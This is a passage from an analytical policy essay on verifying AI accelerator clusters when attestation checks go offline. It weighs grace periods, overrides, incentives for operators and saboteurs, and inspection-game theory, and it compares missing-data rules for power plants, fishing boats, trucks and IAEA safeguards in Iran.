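| 2 of 2 | 17.5 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 95 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.3 seconds | 3 | 3 |

Requiring both of two verifiers to approve makes false approvals harder but doubles the downtime. If two of three must approve, an attacker has to corrupt two verifiers to get a bad machine approved, and one verifier can fail without stopping the cluster. The downtime figure for three of five, a fraction of a second, is unrealistically low because a shared fault would almost certainly cause more.

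The regulator also needs a rule for when verifiers disagree. If two verifiers approve a machine and the third finds altered firmware, a simple count of approvals would let the machine through. The regulator could investigate any finding of tampering while still tolerating one missing answer. But one faulty or dishonest verifier could then trigger an investigation of every machine.

Rival governments could use this method to avoid trusting a single verifier. If each ran three verifiers, a treaty might require approval from two on each side. Neither government could approve a machine alone, and independent failures would block approvals for only about three minutes a year. Either government could still stop the cluster by withdrawing two of its verifiers, so the governments would have to agree in the treaty on what would happen next. Extra verifiers would not help if someone extracted a chip's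 signing key, because they would all accept evidence forged with it.

### An override that leaves a record

Under most of these rules, a sound cluster will stop if an outage lasts long enough. A regulator may therefore want an emergency override that lets the cluster keep running for a limited time without a check. An authorised official could sign an order that lists the accelerators covered, the reason and an expiry time. Anjuna's key manager already lets administrators suspend revocation checks for a limited time in an emergency.

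The override should leave a record that the operator cannot erase. The records from Microsoft's login backup are a useful model, although the backup works automatically rather than by override. Entra labels every access token the backup issued, so an administrator can later list every login that went through during an outage. A regulator would want a similar list of which accelerators ran under an override, for how long, and which checks they missed.

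The outage may also prevent the order from reaching the cluster. A courier could carry it in, or the regulator could leave sealed codes at the site in advance. Each code should work once and only briefly, and the chips should log its use. Because an operator could open a code without a real emergency, the regulator should also count the hours the cluster runs on a code. Four 24-hour codes a year would allow 3.5 × 10^25 operations without a check.

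Overrides can become routine. An official who learns that 100,000 accelerators are idle will be under pressure to sign quickly and to renew the order when it expires. Requiring a second signature for each renewal would make routine renewals harder. The regulator could also publish the number of overrides and their total hours, so that outsiders could see whether emergency overrides had become routine.

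## Who gains from an outage, and how does that change the choice?

Grace periods and overrides help an honest operator through an accidental outage, but they also help anyone who can cause one deliberately. Who benefits from an outage depends on the policy. If checks fail open, the operator can keep running the cluster without verification. A fail-closed policy instead benefits outsiders such as a business rival, a hostile state or an extortionist, who could stop the cluster by cutting it off from the verifier. Whoever runs the verifier could also stop the cluster by not replying.

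Even under a fail-closed rule, the operator has one indirect motive to cause an outage. If it wants the rule repealed, it could cause a few short outages and blame the regulator's service. It would lose work during each one, so this makes sense only if officials are likely to give in.

### What an unverified hour is worth to the operator

Suppose an outage gives the operator T hours without checks, each worth an extra v dollars. Causing the outage costs C, the regulator has a chance *a* of proving who did it, and the penalty is F. An operator that cares only about money will leave the verifier alone if

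C + a × F > v × T.

Rental prices give a rough scale for v. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the AI chip market, gives two hourly rental prices for NVIDIA's B200, which is about as fast as the accelerators in the example cluster. In early December 2026, the index provider SemiAnalysis put the price at $6.62, up from $5.52 three months earlier. Another provider, Ornn, put it at $8.92, up from $6.38. The lower price is safer to use because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. At $6.62, the 100,000 accelerators are worth $662,000 an hour, or $15.9 million a day.

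Permitted work also earns money, so the operator gains only if forbidden work is worth more. The table assumes that the difference in value equals the rental price and that causing an outage costs $1 million. The last two columns show the smallest penalty that would deter the operator.

| Unverified time | Value to the operator | Penalty needed if attribution is 10% likely | Penalty needed if attribution is 50% likely |
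|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $4.0 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| 24 hours | $15.9 million | $149 million | $30 million |
| 7 days | $111 million | $1.1 billion | $220 million |
| 30 days | $477 million | $4.8 billion | $951 million |

At Ornn's price, the penalty for a 24-hour outage with a 10 per cent chance of attribution rises from $149 million to $204 million.

A regulator that knows its maximum penalty can work out the longest safe grace period. With a penalty of $100 million and a 10 per cent chance of attribution, that period is about 17 hours. Multiplying either the penalty or the chance of attribution by five extends it to 77 hours. California's 2025 law on frontier models allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. With a 10 per cent chance of attribution, a $1 million penalty would support a grace period of only 1 hour and 40 minutes, and most of that comes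 from the assumed cost of causing the outage.

The formula gives every hour the same value, but a few hours are worth far more to an operator whose training run is almost finished than to one just starting. A government that wants a military model may also value the time far above any rental price. No realistic fine would deter such a government, so the regulator would have to shorten the grace period.

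### What a stopped hour is worth to a saboteur

Under a fail-closed rule with a grace period of g hours, an outage of D hours stops the cluster for D − g hours. If each of those hours is worth s dollars to a saboteur, it has no reason to act when

C + a × F > s × (D − g),

where C, *a* and F are now the saboteur's own cost, chance of exposure and penalty. C includes the cost of keeping the outage going.

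Suppose a saboteur gains $662,000 for each stopped hour, and pays $1 million to start an outage and $50,000 an hour to sustain it. A 48-hour outage then costs the saboteur $3.4 million. With no grace period, the saboteur gains $31.8 million from it, and if the chance of attribution is 10 per cent, deterrence would require a penalty of $284 million. A 24-hour grace period lowers the required penalty to $125 million. With a 43-hour grace period, the outage costs more than it gains, even if the saboteur is certain to escape.

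A longer grace period therefore gives the saboteur less reason to cause an outage but gives the operator more. The next table shows what a 48-hour outage is worth to each.

| Grace period | Value to a dishonest operator | Value to a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $31.8 million |
| 6 hours | $4.0 million | $27.8 million |
| 24 hours | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| 48 hours | $31.8 million | $0 |

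The two columns always add up to $31.8 million because the example values an unverified hour and a stopped hour equally. But a regulator can fine an operator and inspect its site, while it can seldom punish a foreign intelligence service. It therefore has to rely mainly on making outages harder for a saboteur to sustain, for example with a second network link or a courier who can deliver evidence. These measures also reduce the operator's unverified hours, so they are useful under either rule.

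A saboteur may also want the operator to take the blame. If the regulator fined operators for every unexplained outage, a competitor could stop the cluster and get its operator fined as well. The penalty should therefore depend on evidence of who caused the outage.

### What a false stop costs

Most outages will probably be accidents, and under a fail-closed rule each one that outlasts the grace period stops a cluster whose operator has done nothing wrong. If the cluster's training run saves its state every hour and takes an hour to restart, each stop loses an average of 1.5 hours, worth about $1 million, on top of the outage itself. With no grace period, a ten-minute outage would cost $1.1 million, of which $110,000 is for the ten minutes.

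Two six-hour outages a year would cost about $9.9 million with no grace period and nothing with a 12-hour one. These figures leave out harm to the cluster's customers, which could be larger if hospitals or emergency services relied on it.

The regulator has to weigh this cost against the harm of letting forbidden work continue. Let q be the chance that the operator is using the outage for forbidden work, H the harm that work would do, and K the cost of a stop. Stopping is the better choice if q × H > K, or

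q > K / H.

A one-day stop costs about $16.9 million, including the restart. If a day of forbidden work would do $1 billion of harm, the regulator should stop the cluster whenever q exceeds 1.7 per cent. For $100 million of harm, the threshold rises to 17 per cent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in effect treats the harm as so great that almost any suspicion would justify a stop.

The rule also changes q. Under a fail-closed rule, the operator has little reason to cause outages, so most of the outages the regulator sees will be accidents or sabotage by others. That record doesn't show that failing open would be safe, because the operator would then have a reason to cause more outages.

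### Outages that someone caused on purpose

Deliberate gaps in monitoring have occurred, though intent can be difficult to prove. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range released radioactive material. Two days later, two Russian stations that monitor the air for signs of nuclear tests stopped sending data to the international body in Vienna that runs the network. Two more stopped on 13 August. The station operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary. Two of the stations resumed within about a week and sent their stored data. The timing was suspicious, but the Vienna body did not accuse Russia of switching the stations off.

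In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had four cameras there. Its inspectors later found one destroyed and another badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's recordings were missing. Iran blamed Israel for the attack and did not agree to replacement cameras until December. An outsider's attack had led to months without monitoring, which could benefit the inspected state.

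A year later, in June 2022, Iran openly removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras after the agency's board criticised it. Attribution was certain (*a* = 1 in the model), but the prospective penalty, F, was evidently too small to prevent the removal.

Attackers also disrupted a certificate service in June 2019, when they attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to the certificates of two developers of OpenPGP, a standard for encrypted email. The public servers that distributed the certificates had no way to delete the signatures, and programs that downloaded the certificates could stop working. One of the developers, Robert J. Hansen, advised people at high risk to stop using the servers. Anyone who did so would also stop receiving revocations from them, so the attack could weaken security even for people whose certificates were untouched.

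### Testing whether outages are natural

Even if a regulator cannot explain any single outage, it can ask whether a site has too many. Suppose that clusters of this kind normally have two verification outages a year. If natural outages occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in one quarter follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5:

P(k outages) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k / k!

A quarter has a 61 per cent chance of no outages and about a 0.02 per cent chance, or one in 5,800, of five or more.

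This is the chance that an honest site would have such a quarter, which is different from the chance that a site with such a quarter is honest. A regulator that watched 100 honest clusters for ten years would expect 0.7 of the 4,000 quarters to reach five outages by chance. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

The regulator also has to decide how many outages should raise the alarm. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) evaluates a test that continues indefinitely by its average run length, the average time until an alarm, under lawful and unlawful behaviour. The table compares an honest operator with one that causes two extra outages every quarter.

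| Outages in a quarter that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm per quarter | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to catch the dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 17 years | 8 months |
| 4 | 0.18% | 143 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1,450 years | 17 years |

With a threshold of five, an honest operator is almost never accused, but the dishonest one would continue for 17 years on average. If each induced outage lasted a day, that operator would have eight unverified days a year, enough for almost seven training runs at the EU threshold.

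These figures hold only if outages are independent. A failing switch can cause several in one week, and a storm can cut the same cable twice. If natural outages always came in pairs, with one pair a year on average, the chance of five or more in a quarter would be about 0.2 per cent, more than ten times the chance for independent outages. The regulator can reduce this error by counting outages with the same confirmed cause as one.

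The base rate also has to be accurate. An operator could raise the measured rate from two outages a year to eight by causing extra ones while the regulator was measuring it. Five or more outages in a quarter would then have a 5 per cent probability, which would hardly look suspicious. A regulator would do better to take the rate from many sites with different owners and to test the network links itself.

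With the alarm set at three outages a quarter, a careful operator could still cause one each quarter and go almost three years on average before an alarm. It could also wait for a natural outage and repair the fault slowly, which adds unverified hours without adding to the count. A yearly count would catch some patterns that quarterly counts miss, since an honest site has only a 0.1 per cent chance of eight or more outages in a year. But the regulator also needs to limit total unverified hours, as a cumulative allowance does.

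### Committing to a rule in advance

Game theorists have studied similar contests since the early 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. A regulator faces the same problem if it can't send a team to investigate every outage.

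Suppose a regulator can make three surprise inspections in a year, at most one a month, and the operator wants to break the rules once. In Dresher's game, the operator can count the inspections as they happen, and an inspection in the month of the violation always reveals it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) derives the best probability of inspecting in each period. If a caught operator loses as much as an undetected one gains, the regulator should inspect in the first month with a probability of 67/299, or about 22 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the inspections were spread evenly. The regulator then recalculates the probability each month from the number of months and inspections left.

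The regulator does better if it commits to these odds in advance. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this in 1966 for a single violation, and von Stengel extends the result to several. Without a commitment, a regulator that expected the operator to comply would rather save its inspections, and the operator, knowing this, would sometimes cheat. If the regulator instead announces the odds and chooses the months with a random device that the operator can verify, the operator complies for as long as any inspections remain, even though the odds are the same as before.

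In von Stengel's model, the gain from committing can be large. If the regulator loses 1 unit from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, committing reduces its expected loss in the 12-month example from 0.87 to 0.55. The remaining 0.55 is the chance that the operator can cheat safely because the third and last inspection came before the final month. A regulator could avoid this weakness by investigating each outage with a fixed probability, so that the operator never knows that the last inspection is over. It would need a budget that could cover a year with more investigations than expected.

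Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) define leadership in their survey *Inspection games* as announcing a strategy and committing to it. They assume that only the inspector can lead, because an offender can't credibly commit to breaking the law. But *Commitment versus Flexibility* argues that an offender can move first if the violation is visible and irreversible. An operator could openly disconnect its cluster, finish training a forbidden model and then leave the regulator to decide how to respond. By then, stopping the chips would achieve little, and the regulator might prefer a settlement to a long fight. Licences that expire automatically make this tactic harder, because the chips stop without a new decision.

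### How false alarms change the best rule

If an inspector never raises false alarms, deterrence is fairly simple. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that an inspected party will comply if

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty).

With a gain of $15.9 million and a penalty of $149 million, the chance of detection must exceed 9.6 per cent. This is slightly below the 10 per cent used earlier because Avenhaus assumes an offender who is caught does not keep the gain.

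False alarms make certain compliance impossible in equilibrium unless the inspector commits in advance. An inspector that was sure of compliance would stop checking, since the checks could produce only false alarms, and the inspected party would then cheat. The result is that it cheats some of the time. Let r be the value to the inspector of catching a violation instead of missing it, divided by the cost of a false alarm. Then the chance of a violation is

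q = 1 / (1 + r × chance of detection / chance of a false alarm).

With r at 10, a 70 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, q is 0.7 per cent. Doubling the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent doubles q to 1.4 per cent.

Commitment solves this problem as well. In Avenhaus's second version of the game, the inspector always checks and announces how sensitive the check will be. A more sensitive check catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party no longer gains by cheating, since a higher rate would only add unnecessary false alarms.

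A regulator can use the same reasoning to set the threshold for the outage test. The dishonest operator in the example gains $31.8 million a quarter from its two day-long outages and pays $2 million to cause them. If every alarm leads to an investigation that finds the truth, the penalty needed to deter the operator is more than $2.1 billion with a threshold of five, about $330 million with four, and about $76 million with three. A regulator that could impose at most $100 million should therefore choose three and accept that each honest site will face a needless investigation about once in 17 years.

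The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. An investigation might occupy a few engineers for a week, while an automatic one-day stop would cost the operator $16.9 million. A regulator can therefore use a sensitive test if the only response to an alarm is to send an inspector.

### When the verifier withholds its answers

A verifier can harm an operator by rejecting machines that should pass or by not replying. Not replying is safer for a dishonest verifier because a missing reply could have been a network fault, whereas a false rejection carries the verifier's signature and an outside expert can compare it with the evidence. Under a fail-closed rule, the verifier's owner could withhold replies to stop a competitor's cluster or put pressure on a foreign government, and call the silence an outage.

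Certificate issuers have openly refused service for political reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions stopped some Russian websites from renewing their certificates with Western issuers. Russia's digital ministry set up its own issuer that March, but the major Western browsers did not trust it. An operator whose chips accepted licences from only one foreign government would have even fewer alternatives, which adds to NVIDIA's objection to any built-in power to stop chips.

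A regulator could limit this power by recording where an exchange broke down:

1. The operator sends each piece of evidence to the verifier and to an independent witness, such as a court or a standards body.
2. The witness signs a dated receipt. It does not have to judge the evidence.
3. The verifier has to answer within a set time and send a copy of its answer to the witness.
4. If the witness has the evidence but no answer, the verifier is at fault, and the operator gets a longer grace period.
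5. If the witness has no evidence either, the shorter grace period applies.

An operator could be given more time during an outage if it delivered signed evidence to a witness that the operator and the regulator both trust, over a separate network path. If the verifier did not respond, the operator would then get the extra time instead of having to stop its cluster. A dishonest operator would have to deliver the same evidence, which the regulator could check later. It might try to disable the verifier after delivering evidence from an altered machine, but the witness would then have proof of the violation.

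The regulator should also compare operators, because a fault inside a verifier normally affects every cluster it serves. If the witness holds evidence from ten operators and the verifier repeatedly fails to answer only one of them, that operator should have to explain why.

### A domestic regulator and a treaty between rivals

A domestic regulator has several advantages over a treaty body. It can examine network equipment, question staff and get a court order for the operator's records, which makes it more likely to find out who caused an outage. It can also collect a fine, and an operator can sue it for withholding answers. A modest grace period is therefore safer, because the regulator can act against an operator that abuses it.

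However, they may not be enough to replace checks during the year. Avenhaus analyses a site with an annual inspection that is certain to reveal any violation. If the penalty exceeds the gain from a year of cheating, the inspected party complies even without interim inspections, and adding them only creates false alarms. For the example cluster, a year of unverified time is worth $5.8 billion. Few regulators could impose a penalty that large, so most would need interim inspections.

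Both inequalities are harder to satisfy in a treaty between rivals. Each government may value an unverified day far more than a company would, and each may gain from stopping the other's clusters. Inspectors can see only what the host allows, so they are less likely to find out who caused an outage. The usual penalties, sanctions or suspension of the agreement, also hurt the country that imposes them. A longer grace period makes secret training more attractive and a shorter one makes sabotage more attractive, so changing its length can't solve both problems.

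Neither government would accept a verifier that the other controlled, because under a fail-closed rule the other could shut down its data centres by withholding verification. If each government verified the other's clusters, each could retaliate in kind, but the country with more accelerators would lose more. If one country had a million accelerators under the treaty and the other had 100,000, a day without verification would cost the first $159 million and the second $15.9 million. The first country might reject a fail-closed rule for that reason. The threat of retaliation would also deter less in a crisis, when one side might accept heavy losses to delay the other.

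False alarms are also more dangerous between governments. A broken cable at a company's site leads to an inspection, but the same fault at a military data centre could convince a rival government that secret training had begun. The rival might then restart its own forbidden work before anyone found the fault. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what happens when an answer is missing, such as a visit by resident inspectors within 12 hours, and by letting the inspectors carry evidence out themselves.

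A fixed response, such as an inspection after every outage, also makes refusal easier to interpret. A government that lost a network link by accident has little reason to keep inspectors out of the building, though it may have other secrets there. If it blocks the visit, its rival can judge its intent from the refusal and not from the outage alone.

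## How do regulators in other fields treat missing monitoring data?

Regulators of power plants, fishing boats, trucks and nuclear sites also depend on instruments that sometimes stop reporting. In all four fields, the monitored party controls the instrument or the place where it is installed, and may profit when data go missing. The rules range from charging for each missing hour to keeping a boat in port.

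### Power plants fill the gap with a high estimate

Large US power plants continuously measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys. Under the federal acid rain programme, a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emits. If missing hours counted as zero emissions, a plant could use fewer allowances by switching off the monitor. The plant therefore has to enter an estimate for each missing hour, and the estimates rise as the monitor becomes less reliable.

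The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets four tiers based on the monitor's availability, which is roughly the percentage of the plant's operating hours with valid readings.

Suppose a monitor reads 400 parts per million (ppm) of SO2 in the hour before an outage and 440 in the hour after, an average of 420. In its last 720 hours of valid readings, the 90th percentile was 600 ppm, the 95th percentile was 680 and the highest reading was 900. The maximum potential concentration, a worst case for the plant, is 2,000 ppm. Gas flows up the chimney at a steady rate, so every 200 ppm equals one ton of SO2 an hour.

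| Monitor availability | Estimate for each missing hour | Reported for a 10-hour outage | Reported for a 30-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after; if the outage exceeds 24 hours, the 90th percentile if that is higher | 21 tons | 90 tons |
| 90% to 95% | The same average; if the outage exceeds 8 hours, the 95th percentile if that is higher | 34 tons | 102 tons |
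| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 hours | 45 tons | 135 tons |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 100 tons | 300 tons |

If the plant actually emitted 420 ppm throughout, it released 63 tons in the 30 hours, but it would report 90 tons with a reliable monitor and 300 with a very unreliable one. The higher estimate applies to the whole outage, including the first day. In the top tier, a 24-hour outage therefore adds about 50 tons to the plant's total and a 25-hour outage adds 75, so the plant has a strong reason to finish the repair within a day.

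The plant keeps generating electricity throughout. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the plant emitted more than usual, but the plant needs evidence if it wants a lower figure. In the two lowest tiers, for example, a plant with a scrubber, which removes SO2 from the gas, can use a lower estimate if it can show that the scrubber was working. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also allows a plant to avoid estimates altogether by running a certified backup monitor.

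A plant in the top tier can still benefit from a short outage. A plant without a scrubber could stop its monitor for 24 hours and burn high-sulphur coal that emits 1,500 ppm, using its normal coal in the hours before and after. It would emit 180 tons and report about 50. If the regulator measures availability over 8,760 operating hours, the plant could do this 18 times and stay above 95 per cent, as long as it had no other gaps, though its coal purchases might reveal the scheme.

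The rule for nitrogen oxides is harder to exploit. Even for a short outage, the estimate averages 2,160 hours of valid readings at a similar output, so the plant can't lower it much by choosing two low-emission hours.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

Research on strategic gaps in monitoring data has looked at outdoor air monitors run by state and local governments, which can face costly requirements if their air is too dirty. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped more often on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. The alerts come from the government's own forecasts, so they show when it expected bad readings.

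Mu and colleagues began with a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of switching off during a traffic jam in 2013. The monitor took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

Pollution can rise during predictable monitoring gaps even when nobody tampers with the monitor. Some air monitors run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days, because polluters cut back on monitored ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 4 per cent higher when some daily monitors were offline, and 9 per cent higher at sites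 that sample one day in three.

The inspector general's office did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site, according to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*. But it cited an earlier case in which a Texas polluter used state data to time its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. None of this research covers the monitors inside power-plant chimneys, so it doesn't show how well the substitute estimates deter cheating.

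A regulator of AI clusters could borrow the method of Mu and colleagues and examine when outages happen as well as how many. Suppose a cluster has eight outages in four years, which is normal for its type, but four of them fall in the final weeks of large training runs. If such weeks make up a tenth of the four years, the probability that four or more outages would fall in them by chance is about 0.5 per cent. The regulator would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as network equipment that fails under heavy load, and would need to know when the runs ended, which an operator might prefer not to disclose.

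### Fishing boats report by hand, then stay in port

Fishing vessels in the European Union carry a device that reports their position, so that authorities can see whether they enter closed waters. The rules for a broken device changed on 10 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) sets out what happens:

1. Once the vessel's master knows of the fault, he or she must send the position at least every four hours by some other means, such as a satellite phone.
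2. The monitoring centre in the vessel's home country records these positions separately from automatic ones.
3. A master who misses a report must send it immediately or return to port.
4. Once in port, the vessel may not leave until the authorities confirm that the device is working.
5. If the centre receives no automatic positions for 12 hours, or misses the manual reports, it contacts the master or the operator.
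6. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, the authorities must inspect the device and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it.

The authorities can let a vessel sail with a broken device to get it repaired or replaced, or in exceptional cases when the repair is late. The master must keep reporting by hand during the trip, and also needs permission to remove the device. A foreign vessel that stops reporting must resume reporting immediately or leave EU waters.

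These rules are stricter about starting a trip than continuing one. A boat whose device fails at sea may continue if it supplies other, weaker evidence, but a boat in port has to wait for the repair. This makes sense because a boat in port is safe and close to a technician, whereas ordering every boat with a faulty device home would waste fuel and fishing time.

When a vessel's position is reported by hand, regulators have to trust the master to report it truthfully. Even if every report is true, the vessel could fish illegally between reports. At 10 knots, it could travel 10 nautical miles into a closed area, fish for two hours and return to its starting point in time for the next report.

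That gap will matter more from 10 July 2027, when, according to Ireland's fisheries regulator, the SFPA, working devices will have to report every 30 minutes instead of every two hours. A boat with a broken device now sends half as many positions as one with a working device. It will then send an eighth as many, so a master with something to hide will gain more from a fault.

Because the count toward the three-gap limit restarts each January, a boat could have three gaps in December and three more in January without triggering an investigation. The limit also treats short and long gaps the same, whereas a cumulative allowance in hours would account for their length.

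### Truck drivers go back to paper

Most US truck drivers must use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Regulators use these records to enforce limits on driving time, usually 11 hours in a shift, meant to keep tired drivers off the road. Drivers paid by the mile may want to exceed these limits.

Under guidance from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), a driver whose electronic logging device fails has 24 hours to tell the trucking company, which then has eight days to repair or replace the device. If the device can't record driving hours accurately in the meantime, the driver keeps a paper log or uses another recording system. *Malfunction procedures*, from the compliance-guide publisher J. J. Keller, explains that a company that needs longer must ask for an extension within five days of the malfunction.

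While the device is broken, the truck can stay on the road with a paper log that the driver fills in. A working device flags when someone drives for more than 30 minutes in a day without logging in, but a driver with a paper log can leave that time out. An officer who doubts the log has to find other evidence, such as fuel receipts or toll records.

The fault can also affect earlier evidence. Under the regulation, as quoted in J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026), the driver must reconstruct the current day and the previous seven on paper unless those records still exist or the device can supply them. If a fault wiped the only copy, a driver could rewrite a week that the device had recorded correctly. Sending a copy elsewhere every day would prevent this, both for driving records and for attestation logs that an operator stores on its own site.

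The eight-day limit restarts with each malfunction. If a device failed again one day after every repair, the driver could use paper logs for eight days out of every nine without missing a repair deadline, though the pattern would probably attract an audit. A grace period that restarts after every successful check has the same weakness.

### Nuclear inspectors measure the material again

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material once, then monitor it with cameras and close the container or room with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. As long as the cameras and seals show no interference, inspectors can rely on the original measurement instead of measuring everything again at each visit. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge."

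The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes several defences against a failed camera or seal. Equipment regularly reports on its own condition, so staff can notice faults early. Cameras that transmit remotely also record internally in case the link fails. Where material is hard to remeasure, inspectors normally use two kinds of protection, such as a seal and a camera. If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the IAEA expects to be told by the fastest means available.

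When a seal is broken, inspectors verify the material itself rather than treat the break as proof of theft. If a seal fails on a store of 100 uranium cylinders, they can count the cylinders, check their markings, weigh them and test samples. The plant normally keeps operating in the meantime.

The glossary also describes a stricter arrangement for steps that are hard to reverse. Before a plant welds shut a canister of spent fuel, an automated system can check that the monitoring data and the plant's declarations have arrived and agree. The system notifies the operator that the welding may go ahead only after this check succeeds. Missing data delay the welding but don't stop the rest of the plant.

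### Iran after the cameras came down

Measuring again works only if inspectors can reach the material and know how much there should be. In Iran, the IAEA has lost both that access and that knowledge in two stages.

The first began in June 2022, when Iran started removing cameras installed under its 2015 nuclear deal, one day after the IAEA's board censured it over nuclear material at three undeclared sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The cameras had monitored centrifuge production, among other things. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned that Iran could now build centrifuges and move them to unknown places, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. He gave negotiators three or four weeks to restore the monitoring. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* quotes him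 as calling the remaining window of opportunity "very, very small".

By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their main parts, its heavy water or its uranium ore concentrate (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). New cameras would not have helped, because they couldn't show how many centrifuges had left a workshop in the years before.

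Inspectors could still measure enriched uranium at first, because they continued to visit the enrichment plants. On 13 June 2025, three years after the equipment was removed, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. A deal on new inspection procedures, signed in Cairo in September, lasted until Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. The agency wrote in January 2026 that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially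 impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect it, and Iran answered that the site had been bombed. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in June and September, but not to the bombed sites.

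The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) notes that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. By 13 November 2026, Iran's highly enriched uranium had gone unchecked for 17 months. The agency also did not know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

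Iran and its critics disagree about who caused the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Both sides are partly right. Iran chose to remove the cameras in 2022, and foreign bombing ended the inspections in 2025, but Iran has since kept inspectors away from the damaged sites.

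A refused inspection is therefore ambiguous, because the government may be hiding a diversion or may fear that the findings will reach someone choosing targets for the next attack. Iran has complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed the need for confidentiality. A treaty on AI clusters could face the same problem if inspectors' reports revealed where the most valuable chips were.

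The IAEA puts the burden of proof on the inspected state, which must provide declarations and access. But if the state refuses, the agency can only withhold its assurance and report to its board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. No step in this process automatically shuts down a plant.

### Where the comparison with AI clusters breaks down

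The four regimes allow very different amounts of time before the next step. The last column of the table shows how many operations the 100,000-accelerator cluster from earlier could perform in that time.

| Field | Default when data are missing | Who has to prove what | Time before the next step | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Continue at a penalty | The plant must justify a lower estimate | 24 hours until the estimate rises, in the top tier | 8.6 × 10^24 |
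| Fishing boats | Continue at sea with manual reports; stop once in port | The master must report positions and have the device repaired | 12 hours without automatic positions until the centre makes contact | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Trucks | Continue with manual records | The company must repair the device or justify a delay | 8 days until the repair is due | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Nuclear sites | Continue, but without the IAEA's assurance | The state must provide declarations and access | About a month between checks on highly enriched uranium | 2.6 × 10^26 |

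The cluster could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations several times over within either the truck or the nuclear interval. A trucking company can take eight days to make a repair because a tired driver is dangerous only while driving, and an inspector can order that driver to rest. A regulator of AI clusters has to base its deadlines on how fast the machines compute.

Substitute estimates would work for some limits on computation. Suppose a regulator allowed the cluster 10^26 training operations per quarter and counted each missing hour as training at full speed. A two-day outage would use up 17 per cent of the allowance. An operator that had been training at full speed would gain nothing from the outage, so it would have no incentive to cause one. An honest operator that had spent those two days serving users would lose part of its allowance, but it could recover that part by producing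 an intact log, much as a power plant can show that its scrubber was working.

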